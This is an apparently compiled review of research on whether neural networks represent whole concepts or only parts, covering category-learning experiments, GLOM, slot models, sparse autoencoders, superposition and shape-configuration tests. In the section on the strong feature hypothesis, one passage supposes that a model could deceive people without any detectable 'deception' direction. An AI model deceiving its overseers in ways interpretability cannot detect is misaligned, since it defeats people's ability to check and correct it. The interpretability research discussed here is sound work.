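Later experimenters asked some inference learners to fill in unusual properties as well as typical ones, and these learners remembered both kinds. People who learned by classification also remembered both kinds, not only the properties that separated the categories. In other experiments, inference learners used a wider range of properties, but classification learners were more sensitive to the unusual ones. It seems that people learn what their task makes them predict, and that classification doesn't always teach them only the most diagnostic properties.

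Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, question whether sorting items into categories and inferring their missing features lead to different kinds of representation. They taught some people to sort rocket ships that varied in wing width, stripe length and booster size, and others to infer a missing feature from the category name and the other features. People in both groups mostly reported using rules. Those who learned by inference tended to build their rules around the name, which was always on the screen. On this account, the name changes which rules people try first, and inference learners don't need an image of the typical member.

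In *A New Theory of Classification and Feature Inference Learning*, Colner and Rehder reject accounts based on prototypes and on rules that run from names to features. They propose an exemplar fragment model, in which inference learners follow an anticipatory strategy. If they are right, people can accurately infer a thing's missing features by recalling pieces of examples, so correct inferences would not show that they represent the whole thing.

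Inference learning seems to help more when the task depends on relations. According to *Cognition of relational discovery*, it improved people's learning of relations and their ability to apply them to very different problems, but these people did worse than classification learners during training and on problems similar to those they had practised. A classifier's accuracy on familiar images might therefore not show the advantage that this view predicts.

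In *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, Corral and Carpenter (2024) taught students to recognise whether a described study was a true experiment. Some students classified each study and then saw the answer, while others read the study with the answer attached. In six experiments, with tests up to a week later, the two groups did equally well, even when they had to say what was wrong with a study or how to fix it. Explaining the answers generally helped more than giving the answers alone. Neither group had to predict missing features, so the experiments didn't test inference learning, but they do count against the idea that learning by classifying examples necessarily leaves people with a narrower concept.

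### Keeping parts and wholes together in a network

To represent wholes, a network needs some way to keep track of which parts belong to which whole. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a network that has separate units for red, green, apple and pear. A picture of a red apple and a green pear activates all four units, but so does a picture of a green apple and a red pear, so the activations don't distinguish the two pictures. Similarly, features for wheels, windows and handlebars don't by themselves determine which wheels belong to a car and which to the bicycle beside it.

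Greff and colleagues divide the problem into three tasks: separating the input into things (segregation), keeping the information about each thing apart from the rest (representation), and combining the things in new ways (composition). They argue that ordinary networks do all three poorly because training fixes the routes information takes, while each new picture requires different groupings.

A conventional computer program can represent an object and its parts by setting aside a piece of memory for the object and linking it to the pieces for its parts. A neural network can't create new neurons for each picture. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) describes earlier attempts that reserved a group of neurons, called a capsule, for each type of part in each region of the image. If headlights and eyes share a capsule, it can't indicate whether the whole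 is a car or a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't use the fact that headlights relate to cars much as eyes relate to faces.

Hinton's alternative, an imaginary system called GLOM, gives every location in the image its own column of vectors. A column has about five levels, from small parts up to the whole scene. Over someone's nostril, the levels might come to represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. At each step, the system updates every vector to a weighted average of four things:

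1. a prediction from the level below in the same column, such as "a nose like this belongs to a face like that";
2. a prediction from the level above, such as "at this point in the face there should be a nose";
3. the vector's own previous value;
4. an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns.

The average over nearby columns favours vectors that are already similar. Location x gives location y the weight

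w_xy = e^(β L_x·L_y) / Σ_z e^(β L_x·L_z)

where L_x and L_y are the vectors of the two locations at that level, the dot is their scalar product, z runs over all the locations that x attends to, and β controls how sharply the weights favour similar vectors. Suppose β is 1 and x attends to two neighbours, one on the same face with a product of 4 and one on the wall behind with a product of 1. The weights are then about 0.95 and 0.05. Locations that roughly agree therefore pull one another closer together, and the wall has little influence on them.

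After several steps, the columns should form islands of nearly identical vectors. All locations on the nose share one vector at the nose level, and all locations on the face, including the nose, share another at the face level. Small islands nested inside larger ones represent which parts belong to which wholes. Two faces side by side would form two islands, which solves the problem of the apple and the pear.

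The predictions from above capture how the parts are arranged. The face vector includes the position and orientation of the face relative to the camera. Given this vector and a location, the same small network predicts a nose in one place and a mouth in another. If a picture showed the mouth above the eyes, the parts would imply faces in incompatible positions, and the columns would not easily converge on one vector.

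Hinton would train the system by removing regions from images and having it reconstruct them, with an added reward for agreement between levels. The regions would have to be large enough that recognising familiar objects helps to fill them in. He says that the paper doesn't describe a working system. It shows one way a network with fixed connections could represent wholes, and leaves open whether the networks people train do anything like this.

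Other researchers have built object-centred models, which compress an image into a small number of vectors called slots, in the hope that each slot will represent one object. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) adds a second layer of slots for parts. One version divides the image into objects and then each object into parts, while the other finds parts first and groups them into objects. Both start from the features of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and learn by reconstructing those features from the slots.

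The researchers checked the slots against photographs in which people had outlined objects and their parts. They counted a part as located if the overlap between a slot's region and the part's outline covered at least half of their combined area. The objects-first model located 2.2% of the parts and the parts-first model 1.7%. When a model located both a part and its object, it assigned the part to the right object at least 96% of the time, but these cases made up less than 1% of all the parts. The strict standard probably accounts for some of the failures, since small parts are hard to outline with coarse image patches.

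The researchers also gave the slots to a language model and had it answer questions about the images.

| What the language model received | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| All DINOv2 features, ungrouped | 49.3% |
| Part slots from the objects-first model | 48.6% |
| 35 slots with no hierarchy | 48.1% |
| Object slots from the objects-first model | 47.7% |
| 7 slots with no hierarchy | 47.5% |

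Part slots helped slightly, but ungrouped features did better than any arrangement of slots, and the same was true when the language model wrote captions. Explicit slots for wholes evidently aren't necessary for this task, though the ungrouped features may still contain information about wholes.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the training objective. A model can reconstruct a chair equally well as one object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as a collection of surfaces, and nothing in the objective favours the division people would choose. They suggest that video, language or interaction with objects could supply the information that still images lack. A chair's legs move with its seat, for example, which is a reason to group them. Their result weakens the claim that reconstruction alone leads a network to divide things as people do. It has less bearing on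 Hinton's proposal, because these models reconstructed features they had already seen and didn't have to predict missing ones.

### Networks trained to predict what is missing

Many current networks learn by prediction. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before, and some vision models learn to fill in blanked-out patches of images. Such a network resembles, in some ways closely, someone who learns about bugs by completing them. Text often names a thing and then mentions its properties, so the model in effect has to predict "batteries" from "flashlight". It has to predict unusual properties as well as typical ones, as inference learners did in the later experiments.

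Training a network to predict missing parts of its input also weakens the mechanism in Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, because the network can keep learning from a car image after a classifier would have stopped.

The analogy fails in other ways. The bug learners saw the species name on every trial. A vision model that fills in patches gets no name, and a language model gets one only when the text includes it. Without a name, either model must work out what the thing is before it can use that knowledge, and it will do so only if this improves its predictions enough.

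A network can often fill in a missing part from nearby cues, without representing the whole. The words "in front" are usually followed by "of", whatever the text is about. A small gap in a car door can be filled by continuing the surrounding paint. This is why Hinton asks for large missing regions. Continuing the surrounding colour wouldn't have worked for the bugs, because the colour of a bug's body didn't run on into its missing legs.

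Word association can also be mistaken for a representation of a whole concept. Given "The flashlight wouldn't turn on, so she replaced the", a model could predict "batteries" because "flashlight", "replaced" and "batteries" often occur together. A more informative test would first specify that this flashlight has no batteries and runs on a hand crank. A model that represents how the parts of a flashlight work together should then change its prediction.

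Still, rare gains can add up over a large amount of text. On Marty and colleagues' account of learning as compression, a representation that takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits on one word in a thousand makes up for its description length after 10 million words, and large language models train on trillions. Local cues would therefore delay networks from learning to represent the whole but not prevent it, provided that some predictions depend on the whole and that gradient descent can find the representation.

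Whether vision models trained without labels learn to represent whole objects depends largely on the training method. Some learn by giving similar representations to two crops of the same photograph, rather than by predicting a missing part. Hinton argues that this makes little sense for learning about objects, because the two crops may contain different ones. If one crop shows a car and a cyclist, and the other shows the cyclist and a shop, training still pushes their representations together. The method suits scenes better, because both crops show the same street.

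The 2026 experiment with slots doesn't test the analogy directly, because all of its slot models learned by reconstruction and none by naming. A direct test would repeat Chin-Parker and Ross's design with networks. Researchers would train two copies of one network on the same images, one to name the category and the other to fill in missing parts. They would then use probes to look for properties that are typical of a category but useless for identifying it. If the argument from prediction is right, these properties should be easier to find in the network that learned to fill in parts. Images with rearranged parts could separately test whether it had learned how the parts are arranged. A positive result would show that the network as a whole represents more of the concept, but this knowledge could still be divided among many features, each of which responds to only part of the concept.

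## The case that the whole is spread over many units

On the third view, a network may represent whole cars even if a feature labelled "car" responds only to wheels, because many units together may represent the concept while each one represents only part of it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces this idea, known as distributed coding, to neuroscience, where it competed with the idea that a few cells carry each piece of information.

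An invented example shows how well a distributed code can work. Suppose 20 units each respond to 60% of cars and 20% of other images, independently of one another. If a later layer reports a car whenever at least eight units are active, its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.97. Switching off one unit lowers the sensitivity only to 0.96. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would therefore find 20 poor car detectors, none of which would seem to matter. Real units don't respond independently, so combining them helps less than this.

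### Concepts without a unit of their own

Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks learn at least some human concepts but probably don't store them in individual units. On his definition, part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present (coactivation) and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the network's predictions (functional role). The part can be one unit or a combination of units.

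His evidence that networks learn general concepts includes transfer learning, in which researchers reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and get good results from little new data. His evidence against single units comes largely from network dissection, a 2017 method that compares the image region where a unit is most active with the region people have marked as showing a concept. The score is the area the regions share divided by the total area they cover. The threshold for a match was 0.04, and even the best displayed examples reached only about 0.30. In one ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units matched "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units lowered performance on a class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case.

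A distributed code would produce this pattern, but so would units that had little to do with recognising aeroplanes. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also do little harm, but he cites no test of this. The 2016 study of AlexNet suggests that groups can matter a lot, since switching off just nine influential filters removed most of a class's score.

Networks also don't seem to need units devoted to particular classes. Freiesleben describes experiments in which researchers discouraged units from responding more to some classes than to others during training. The networks classified as well as before, and sometimes better.

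### Single units and combinations, judged by people

If concepts are spread over units, some weighted sums of units should be easier to interpret than the units themselves. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments on this question, with 560 recruits and 15,720 responses.

The researchers chose 80 neurons from a ResNet50. For each one, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and used matrix factorisation to describe the network's activations on those images as sums of a few directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then saw nine images that strongly activated either the neuron or the direction, nine that activated it weakly, and two more in the middle. They chose which of the two belonged with the strongly activating images.

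People did better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. It remained in the second experiment, where the researchers matched the kinds of object in the two sets of images as closely as they could so that people couldn't succeed just by telling fish from dogs. Switching off a direction also generally lowered the network's score for the correct class more than switching off a neuron did. This may be partly because a direction draws on many units, so removing it takes more out of the layer.

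The researchers caution that their task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, not whether people understand the feature. It also doesn't measure how much of a concept a direction covers. A direction for wheels would do very well in this task, perhaps better than a direction for cars, because pictures of cars vary more. The experiments are good evidence that combinations of units are a better place to look than single units, but they can't show that any one combination represents a whole concept.

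Looking along the wrong directions can also hide information. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 comparison of sparse and non-sparse versions of the same word vectors. The two versions predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but on a test of whether people could interpret the individual dimensions, the sparse version scored 92.33% and the other 46.33%.

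### Does every concept have its own direction?

A concept could be spread over many units and still correspond to a single direction in activation space. Each unit would then capture only part of the concept, but one SAE feature could capture all of it. If the concept needs several directions, a single feature will also capture only part of it.

Much interpretability research assumes one direction per concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the middle layers of language models store features linearly. Researchers usually combine it with superposition, the idea that a layer holds more features than it has units by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition would explain why a neuron responds to both cats and cars, since several directions would involve the same neuron. *Superposition is not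 just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this could also happen if the features were exactly perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two versions of the linear hypothesis. The weak version, which Smith considers well supported, is that some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them do. If each direction also has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Smith doubts this for several reasons.

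A catalogue of features can grow without becoming more accurate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with capacity for more than six features might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. All nine would be easy to label, but the "red triangle" feature would miss red circles and red squares, and nothing in the catalogue would show that the network has a single direction for red.

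Calling a wheel feature "car" makes its label too broad, but labels can also be too narrow. When Smith studied how small language models handle grammar, some SAE features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly suggested more specific roles. Labels based on those examples would have missed the features' broader role.

Smith's most general objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A network could move a chess knight correctly using many small circuits and rules of thumb, without any feature that represents the rule. Some of its knowledge must be tacit, because if applying a rule always required another explicit representation of how to apply it, the process would never end. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may also prefer a move for reasons that exist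 only in the search as a whole. Smith suggests that goals and deception might work the same way. If so, a model could deceive people without having a "deception" direction to find.

Smith has since written that "is wrong" would have been a better title. The argument shows that some knowledge can't have its own direction, but it doesn't show how much, or whether that knowledge includes the concepts people most want to find.

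### Concepts that need several dimensions

The months of the year form a circle, because January follows December. We can place month m at the point (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)). A single direction that points at June gives May and July the same value, 0.87, so distinguishing them requires a second direction.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular representations in language models. They tested whether the models used them for modular addition, in which sums wrap around, as when three months after November is February. When the researchers moved a model's internal state along the circle, its output changed as predicted.

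An SAE gives each feature only one direction. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and only one feature is active at each point, which it must reproduce to within 0.1. The error for a point at angle δ from the feature's direction is sin δ, so a feature covers only the points within about 5.7 degrees on either side. Covering the whole circle takes 32 features, and each looks like a detector for one arc.

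Far fewer features would be enough if several could be active at once. Four features that point right, left, up and down can reproduce every point exactly. But SAE training also penalizes the total size of the feature values. For a point halfway between right and up, the two features each need a value of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A feature that points directly at it needs a value of only 1, so adding one cuts the penalty for that point by 29%. Adding features in the remaining gaps reduces the penalty further for the same reason.

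Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that splitting a concept into narrow slices can give an SAE a lower loss than representing it with a compact set of perpendicular directions. The proof applies when the concept has two or more dimensions, the SAE has more features than it needs, and the penalty is small relative to the activations. The number of slices rises quickly with the number of dimensions. When one feature at a time must represent the concept, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of slices for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere.

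Dalili and Mahdavi tested SAEs on a circle, a sphere and a helix, each placed in a 64-dimensional space with 5% noise. Five kinds of SAE, with 256 features each, split every shape over tens to hundreds of near-duplicate features. Their alternative collects directions into groups and decides which groups are active by their overall strength. It doesn't penalise each direction within a group, so using two directions together is penalised no more than using one. A further penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within a group. With the same total number of directions, this method represented each shape with one group.

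The results on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, were similar. Earlier SAEs had used 35 features for days, months and years, whereas a single group of six directions responded to all of these and to seasons. The group covers the broader concept "time" better, but it doesn't provide a separate feature for "month". Six directions may also leave something out, since it took 14 dimensions to account for 90% of the variation in GPT-2's activations on sentences about time, though some of that variation presumably came from the rest of the sentence. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding the group doesn't explain how the values are arranged inside it.

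Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that trained SAEs tend to represent a curved concept partly with a compact group of features and partly with local features that each cover a small piece of it. They recommend searching for groups of features that belong together instead of inspecting features one by one.

### What "it is in the population" has to specify

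The obvious objection to the third view is that whenever a feature misses some cases of a concept, a defender can reply that other units cover them, so no failure counts against the view. The claim is also trivial if it means only that the units together contain enough information to identify the concept. The pixels in a photograph of a car contain the information needed to recognise it, and a powerful enough classifier can extract that information, but we wouldn't conclude that the camera has the concept of a car.

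The claim can be tested once someone specifies which units or directions carry the concept and how to combine them. Freiesleben's two conditions then apply to the combination as they would to a single unit. In the invented example, the combination is the 20 units, and the rule is to check whether eight are active. The rule should work on new cars, and disabling all 20 units should stop the network from recognising cars.

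The circle found by Engels and colleagues meets this standard reasonably well, because they specified the circle and then changed the model's output by moving along it. The calendar that Dalili and Mahdavi recovered from their GPT-2 group is weaker evidence. They fitted a map from the group's six dimensions to a circle with the months in the right order, then checked that the seasons also came out in order. The fit could have produced much of that order on its own, because it had six adjustable weights per coordinate and only 12 months, with none held back for testing.

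Tacit knowledge is harder to test in this way, because there may be no combination to specify. In that case, researchers can still test what the network does, but they can't treat a feature's failure as evidence that the knowledge is somewhere else.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more definite account of which combinations matter. They assume that a model's representation of any text is a sum

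f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each a is a fixed direction, each z is the strength of one feature, and at most K of the M features are active at once. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, this description is essentially unique. Any smaller set of directions that describes the representations exactly must use at least twice as many features on some texts. Peng and colleagues therefore call these features atoms.

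They also prove that, under suitable conditions, larger SAEs recover more of the atoms, beginning with the most common. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for both, but separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more useful because they make it easier to describe a tree in a field.

The theory predicts that many features in a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had close matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components, a standard alternative, shared at most 15%.

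On this account, many partial features appear because the SAE is too small or too sparse. For example, an SAE with room for only two features to cover pets does best by learning "dog plus pet" and "cat plus pet", so no feature responds to every pet. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Similarly, a feature for the initial letter "a" responded to 96% of the inputs beginning with "ab" in an SAE with 512 features, 24% with 2,048 and 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features at once.

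If the theory is right, a concept such as "pet" is spread over many units but has one direction, and a large enough SAE can find it. The months fit this theory less easily. Peng and colleagues suggest that curved shapes can arise from ordinary atoms that tend to be active together, and show that small sets of features recover the structure of dates and colours. If so, the slices would be real components of the representation, whereas Dalili and Mahdavi treat them as products of the SAE's penalty. The uniqueness proof can't settle this, because it assumes directions distinct enough for each feature's strength to be recoverable, which rules out nearly identical directions for neighbouring arcs.

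Colour would make a good test, since hue is a circle with no natural breaks. Researchers could train several SAEs on the internal activations of a text-generating model, which Peng and colleagues didn't study. The SAEs should all find the same hue features if those features are atoms, but should divide the circle in different places if the features are arbitrary slices.

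## Do vision networks use the arrangement of parts?

Cutting up a photograph of a car and shuffling the pieces leaves the wheels, windows and doors in the picture, but they no longer form a car. A network that represents only the most diagnostic parts should classify the shuffled picture about as well as the original. A network that represents whole cars should do much worse, whether it represents the whole with one feature or with many units together. Shuffling can therefore provide evidence for or against the view that networks represent only parts, but it can't distinguish between these two ways of representing the whole.

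### Silhouettes

A silhouette has no colour, texture or background, so a network can recognise it only from its outline. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested three convolutional networks, trained only on photographs, on drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in grey and as silhouettes. The networks named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Their accuracy was about 15 points lower on the grey drawings and fell about another 30 points, to roughly 40%, on the silhouettes. People also did considerably worse on the silhouettes.

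Kubilius and colleagues then used nine invented shapes that varied in their overall proportions (tall, square or wide) and in the style of their outlines (spiky, smooth or blocky). People judged shapes with the same outline style to be similar, and those shapes also produced similar activations in the upper layers of the networks. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned to represent shape much as people do. But a short stretch of outline is enough to tell spiky from smooth, so a network could group the shapes this way without representing their overall form.

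Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested whether networks classify objects by their overall shape. Their main network was VGG-19, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. The correct name was among its five most probable answers for 20 of 40 silhouettes. Some of its mistakes suggested that it used short pieces of the outline. For a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch".

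The researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One version rearranged the parts but kept most of the local edges. The other kept the overall shape but had a saw-toothed outline. Ten people tried to name the rearranged objects, and ten others tried to name the saw-toothed ones.

| Silhouettes | Named correctly by people after one second | Right name in VGG-19's top five |
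|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97% (24 other objects) | 6 of 6 |
| Parts rearranged | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Saw-toothed outline | 92% | 0 of 6 |

This reversal is striking, but it comes from only six pictures and one network. Rearranging the parts also cut the average probability of the right answer by more than half, so the arrangement did have some effect. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven. All the human participants pointed out that the rearranged objects weren't real examples of their categories, but VGG-19 couldn't do this because it has to divide its probability among 1,000 categories, which don't include "pieces of a violin". The saw-teeth added a misleading cue as well as removing useful ones, and the network often responded with poodles and other curly-haired dogs.

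A simpler experiment avoids the problem of the missing category. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describe their earlier work training networks to tell squares from circles. The networks classified a square with sides made of small curved pieces as a circle, and a circle made of small corners as a square. AlexNet, VGG-19 and the more modern ResNet-50 all behaved similarly.

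Even so, the networks could have represented overall shape without using it in their answers, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem.

### Comparing pictures inside the network

One way around the latency problem is to compare the network's activations instead of its answers. If one change to a picture moves the activations further than another, the network is more sensitive to the first change. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) used these distances to look for several known effects in human vision.

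One of these effects concerns where an object is cut. People find it hard to spot an object with a gap between its natural parts among intact copies, and much easier if the gap is somewhere unnatural. A natural cut therefore seems to change the object less. Jacob and colleagues computed

(U − N) / (U + N)

where N is how far a natural cut moves the activations from those for the intact object, and U is how far an unnatural cut moves them. A positive value matches human perception. In VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, the index was positive in the middle layers and negative in the later ones. None of the five trained networks they tested had a positive index in the last layer, which was their criterion.

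This result fits poorly with both the view that networks represent wholes and a simple version of the parts view. The networks may depend on pieces of objects, but those pieces don't seem to be the ones people would name. Similarly, when people annotated AlexNet's filters, only 7% responded consistently to a recognisable part.

Jacob and colleagues also tested the networks on large shapes made of small ones. People notice a change in the large shape more readily than a change in the small ones. In all five trained networks, changing the small shapes had the larger effect on the last layer. In a VGG-16 with random weights, changing the large shape had the larger effect, so the preference for local shape came from training the network to classify objects rather than from its architecture. The researchers speculate that the cause is the training set, ImageNet, because about 90 of its 1,000 categories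 are dogs and telling breeds apart requires attention to detail.

Training had the opposite effect in the case of faces. A face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down looks grotesque, but it looks normal when the whole picture is upside down. A detector for upright eyes can't explain this, because turning the eyes over changes its response equally whether the face is upright or upside down. The effect requires sensitivity to how the eyes are oriented relative to the face. Jacob and colleagues found only a weak effect, in some middle and later layers, in the VGG-16 trained on objects. In a network with a similar architecture trained to recognise faces, the effect grew steadily from layer to layer and was still strong at the end.

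### Relations between shapes

In the 2023 study, Baker and colleagues tested whether networks had trouble with spatial relations in general. They trained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, whether a dot lay inside a closed figure, and which of two polygons had more sides. They retrained only the last layer of AlexNet to find out whether the network already represented a relation, and retrained every layer to find out whether it could learn one.

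AlexNet judged whether shapes were the same with 54% accuracy when only its last layer was retrained (chance is 50%). Retraining every layer helped, but accuracy was still near chance on new shapes. Networks that had learned to compare polygons with three to five sides were at chance on polygons with six to ten. People learned all three relations from a few examples and easily applied them to new shapes.

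These failures are only indirect evidence about object recognition. To use the arrangement of a car's parts, a network needs to represent where wheels go relative to windows, but it doesn't need a general rule that works for any pair of shapes. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also found that ResNet-50 could learn a standard set of same-or-different problems to high accuracy from 28,000 images. They add that people come to these tests with a lifetime of visual experience, so their ability to learn from a few examples doesn't show that the human visual system works differently from a network.

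### A network that can't use distant parts

A test of whether networks use arrangement should be one they can't pass by other means, and BagNet-33 can be used to check this. It is a version of ResNet-50 in which each unit, even in the last convolutional layer, receives input from a square of at most 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard 224-by-224 image. The network computes how strongly each square supports each category and combines the results, so it can't represent where one square lies relative to a distant one.

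BagNet-33 still assigns 61.28% of ImageNet's test photographs to the correct category out of 1,000. This is good evidence that small parts carry much of the information a classifier needs, though standard networks do better and may use the arrangement of parts to do so.

Funke and colleagues used BagNet-33 to check a task they had designed, which was to tell whether a line closed to form a figure or stayed open, among shorter distracting lines. They expected this to require following the whole line, but BagNet-33 was right nearly 90% of the time. It could detect the end of a line next to a short edge, a combination that appeared only when the figure was open. A task that seems to require the whole may therefore contain a local cue that its designers missed.

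### Scrambling features instead of pictures

Cutting up a picture damages its parts as well as their arrangement, because some cuts go through a wheel or an eye, and the cuts add new edges. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by scrambling a network's features after it had detected them.

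The researchers first trained a base network whose units each covered only a small square of the image, at least 11 pixels across. They then froze it and trained a follow-up network that could combine its features from across the image. In one condition the features stayed in place, and in another the researchers shuffled their positions in the same way for every image. If arrangement doesn't matter, the follow-up network should do equally well in both conditions.

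The results differed between sketches and photographs. The researchers used about 75,000 sketches of objects, about 37,000 photographs of animals, and ImageNet. On the sketches, which have no colour or texture, the follow-up network greatly improved accuracy when the base network's units were small, and shuffling removed part of this gain. On the two sets of photographs, the gain was small and shuffling removed all of it. A follow-up network that couldn't combine neighbouring locations helped only slightly, so the gain didn't come just from adding layers.

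In another test, Farahat and colleagues trained the follow-up network normally and shuffled the features only after training. With the smallest base units, classes in the animal set kept between 61% and 96% of their original scores, and classes in ImageNet kept between 5% and 91%. Zebra, brain coral and rapeseed, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the classes that lost least, while water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among those that lost most. A single network can therefore recognise zebras mainly from their stripes and locomotives partly from how their features are arranged.

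This is what one would expect if networks learn whichever cues are easiest and good enough. It also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since they used different objects and different kinds of picture. But the networks' use of arrangement was limited even on sketches, where base units more than 47 pixels across (about 4% of the image's area) brought little further improvement. Farahat and colleagues conclude that their networks used arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and they found no evidence that the networks captured an object's overall shape.

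### The smallest recognisable picture

Another approach is to reduce a picture until most people can no longer recognise the object. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, repeatedly made pictures slightly smaller or less sharp to find minimal images, which people could still recognise but could not if the images were reduced even slightly further. More than 15,000 people took part, according to slides from CBMM, the research centre that funded the work. In one example from the slides, 93% of people recognised the minimal image and 3% recognised a slightly reduced version.

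The difference between two such figures, called the recognition gap, averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models of the time on the same pairs of images. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked, and that people are more sensitive to the precise configuration of features than the models were.

Funke and colleagues pointed out that this comparison guarantees a gap for people but not for a model. The search picks the last crop that people can recognise before they fail, and a model may fail at a different crop of the same picture. They therefore repeated the search on the original pictures with BagNet-33 instead of people. They cropped each picture until the network's probability for the right class fell below 0.5, then compared the last successful crop with the best of its reduced versions. The average gap was 0.99.

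An earlier study by other researchers found a similar reversal. When a machine selected the crops, a network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. People and networks evidently depend on different details, but the original figures don't show that networks are less sensitive to small changes. A sharp drop is also poor evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts, since BagNet-33, which can't relate distant parts, produced a nearly perfect drop.

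### Object anagrams

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that can't be solved from the parts alone. Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

To make a pair, such as a wolf and an elephant, the researchers used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. At every step, the generator estimated what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. The researchers then rearranged the picture's tiles and had the generator estimate what to remove to make the new arrangement look more like an elephant. They put the second estimate back in the original tile order and combined it with the first. After many steps, the tiles looked like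 a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The researchers made 72 pairs from nine animals.

A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

Random guessing among the nine animals would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network whose answer depended only on which tiles were present would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair.

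Real networks might do better than that by using the seams between tiles, since different tiles meet in each picture. BagNet-33 helps check this because its 33-pixel squares can straddle a seam. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, including several of those below.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score | Pairs right (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Category labels | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
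| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are transformers of about the same size, with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP got 39 more pairs right. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is evidently a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. The best models scored almost as well as people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

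High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. SigLIP recognised both animals in 56 pairs, which it could not have done from the tiles alone, and BagNet-33's poor result makes it unlikely that small cues at the seams explain this success. A low score does not necessarily mean that a network ignores arrangement. The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, so a network trained only on photographs might fail to recognise a painted wolf however its tiles were arranged. Because a pair counts only if both pictures are recognised, a network that got half the pictures right, independently of one another, would score 25%, about the same as the supervised ViT-B/16.

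The reason for SigLIP's advantage is also unclear. It learned from captions, but it also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. The researchers obtained its answers by matching each picture with category names, whereas ViT-B/16 used a classifier trained on labels. Doshi and colleagues credit training objectives that encourage consistency across the whole image.

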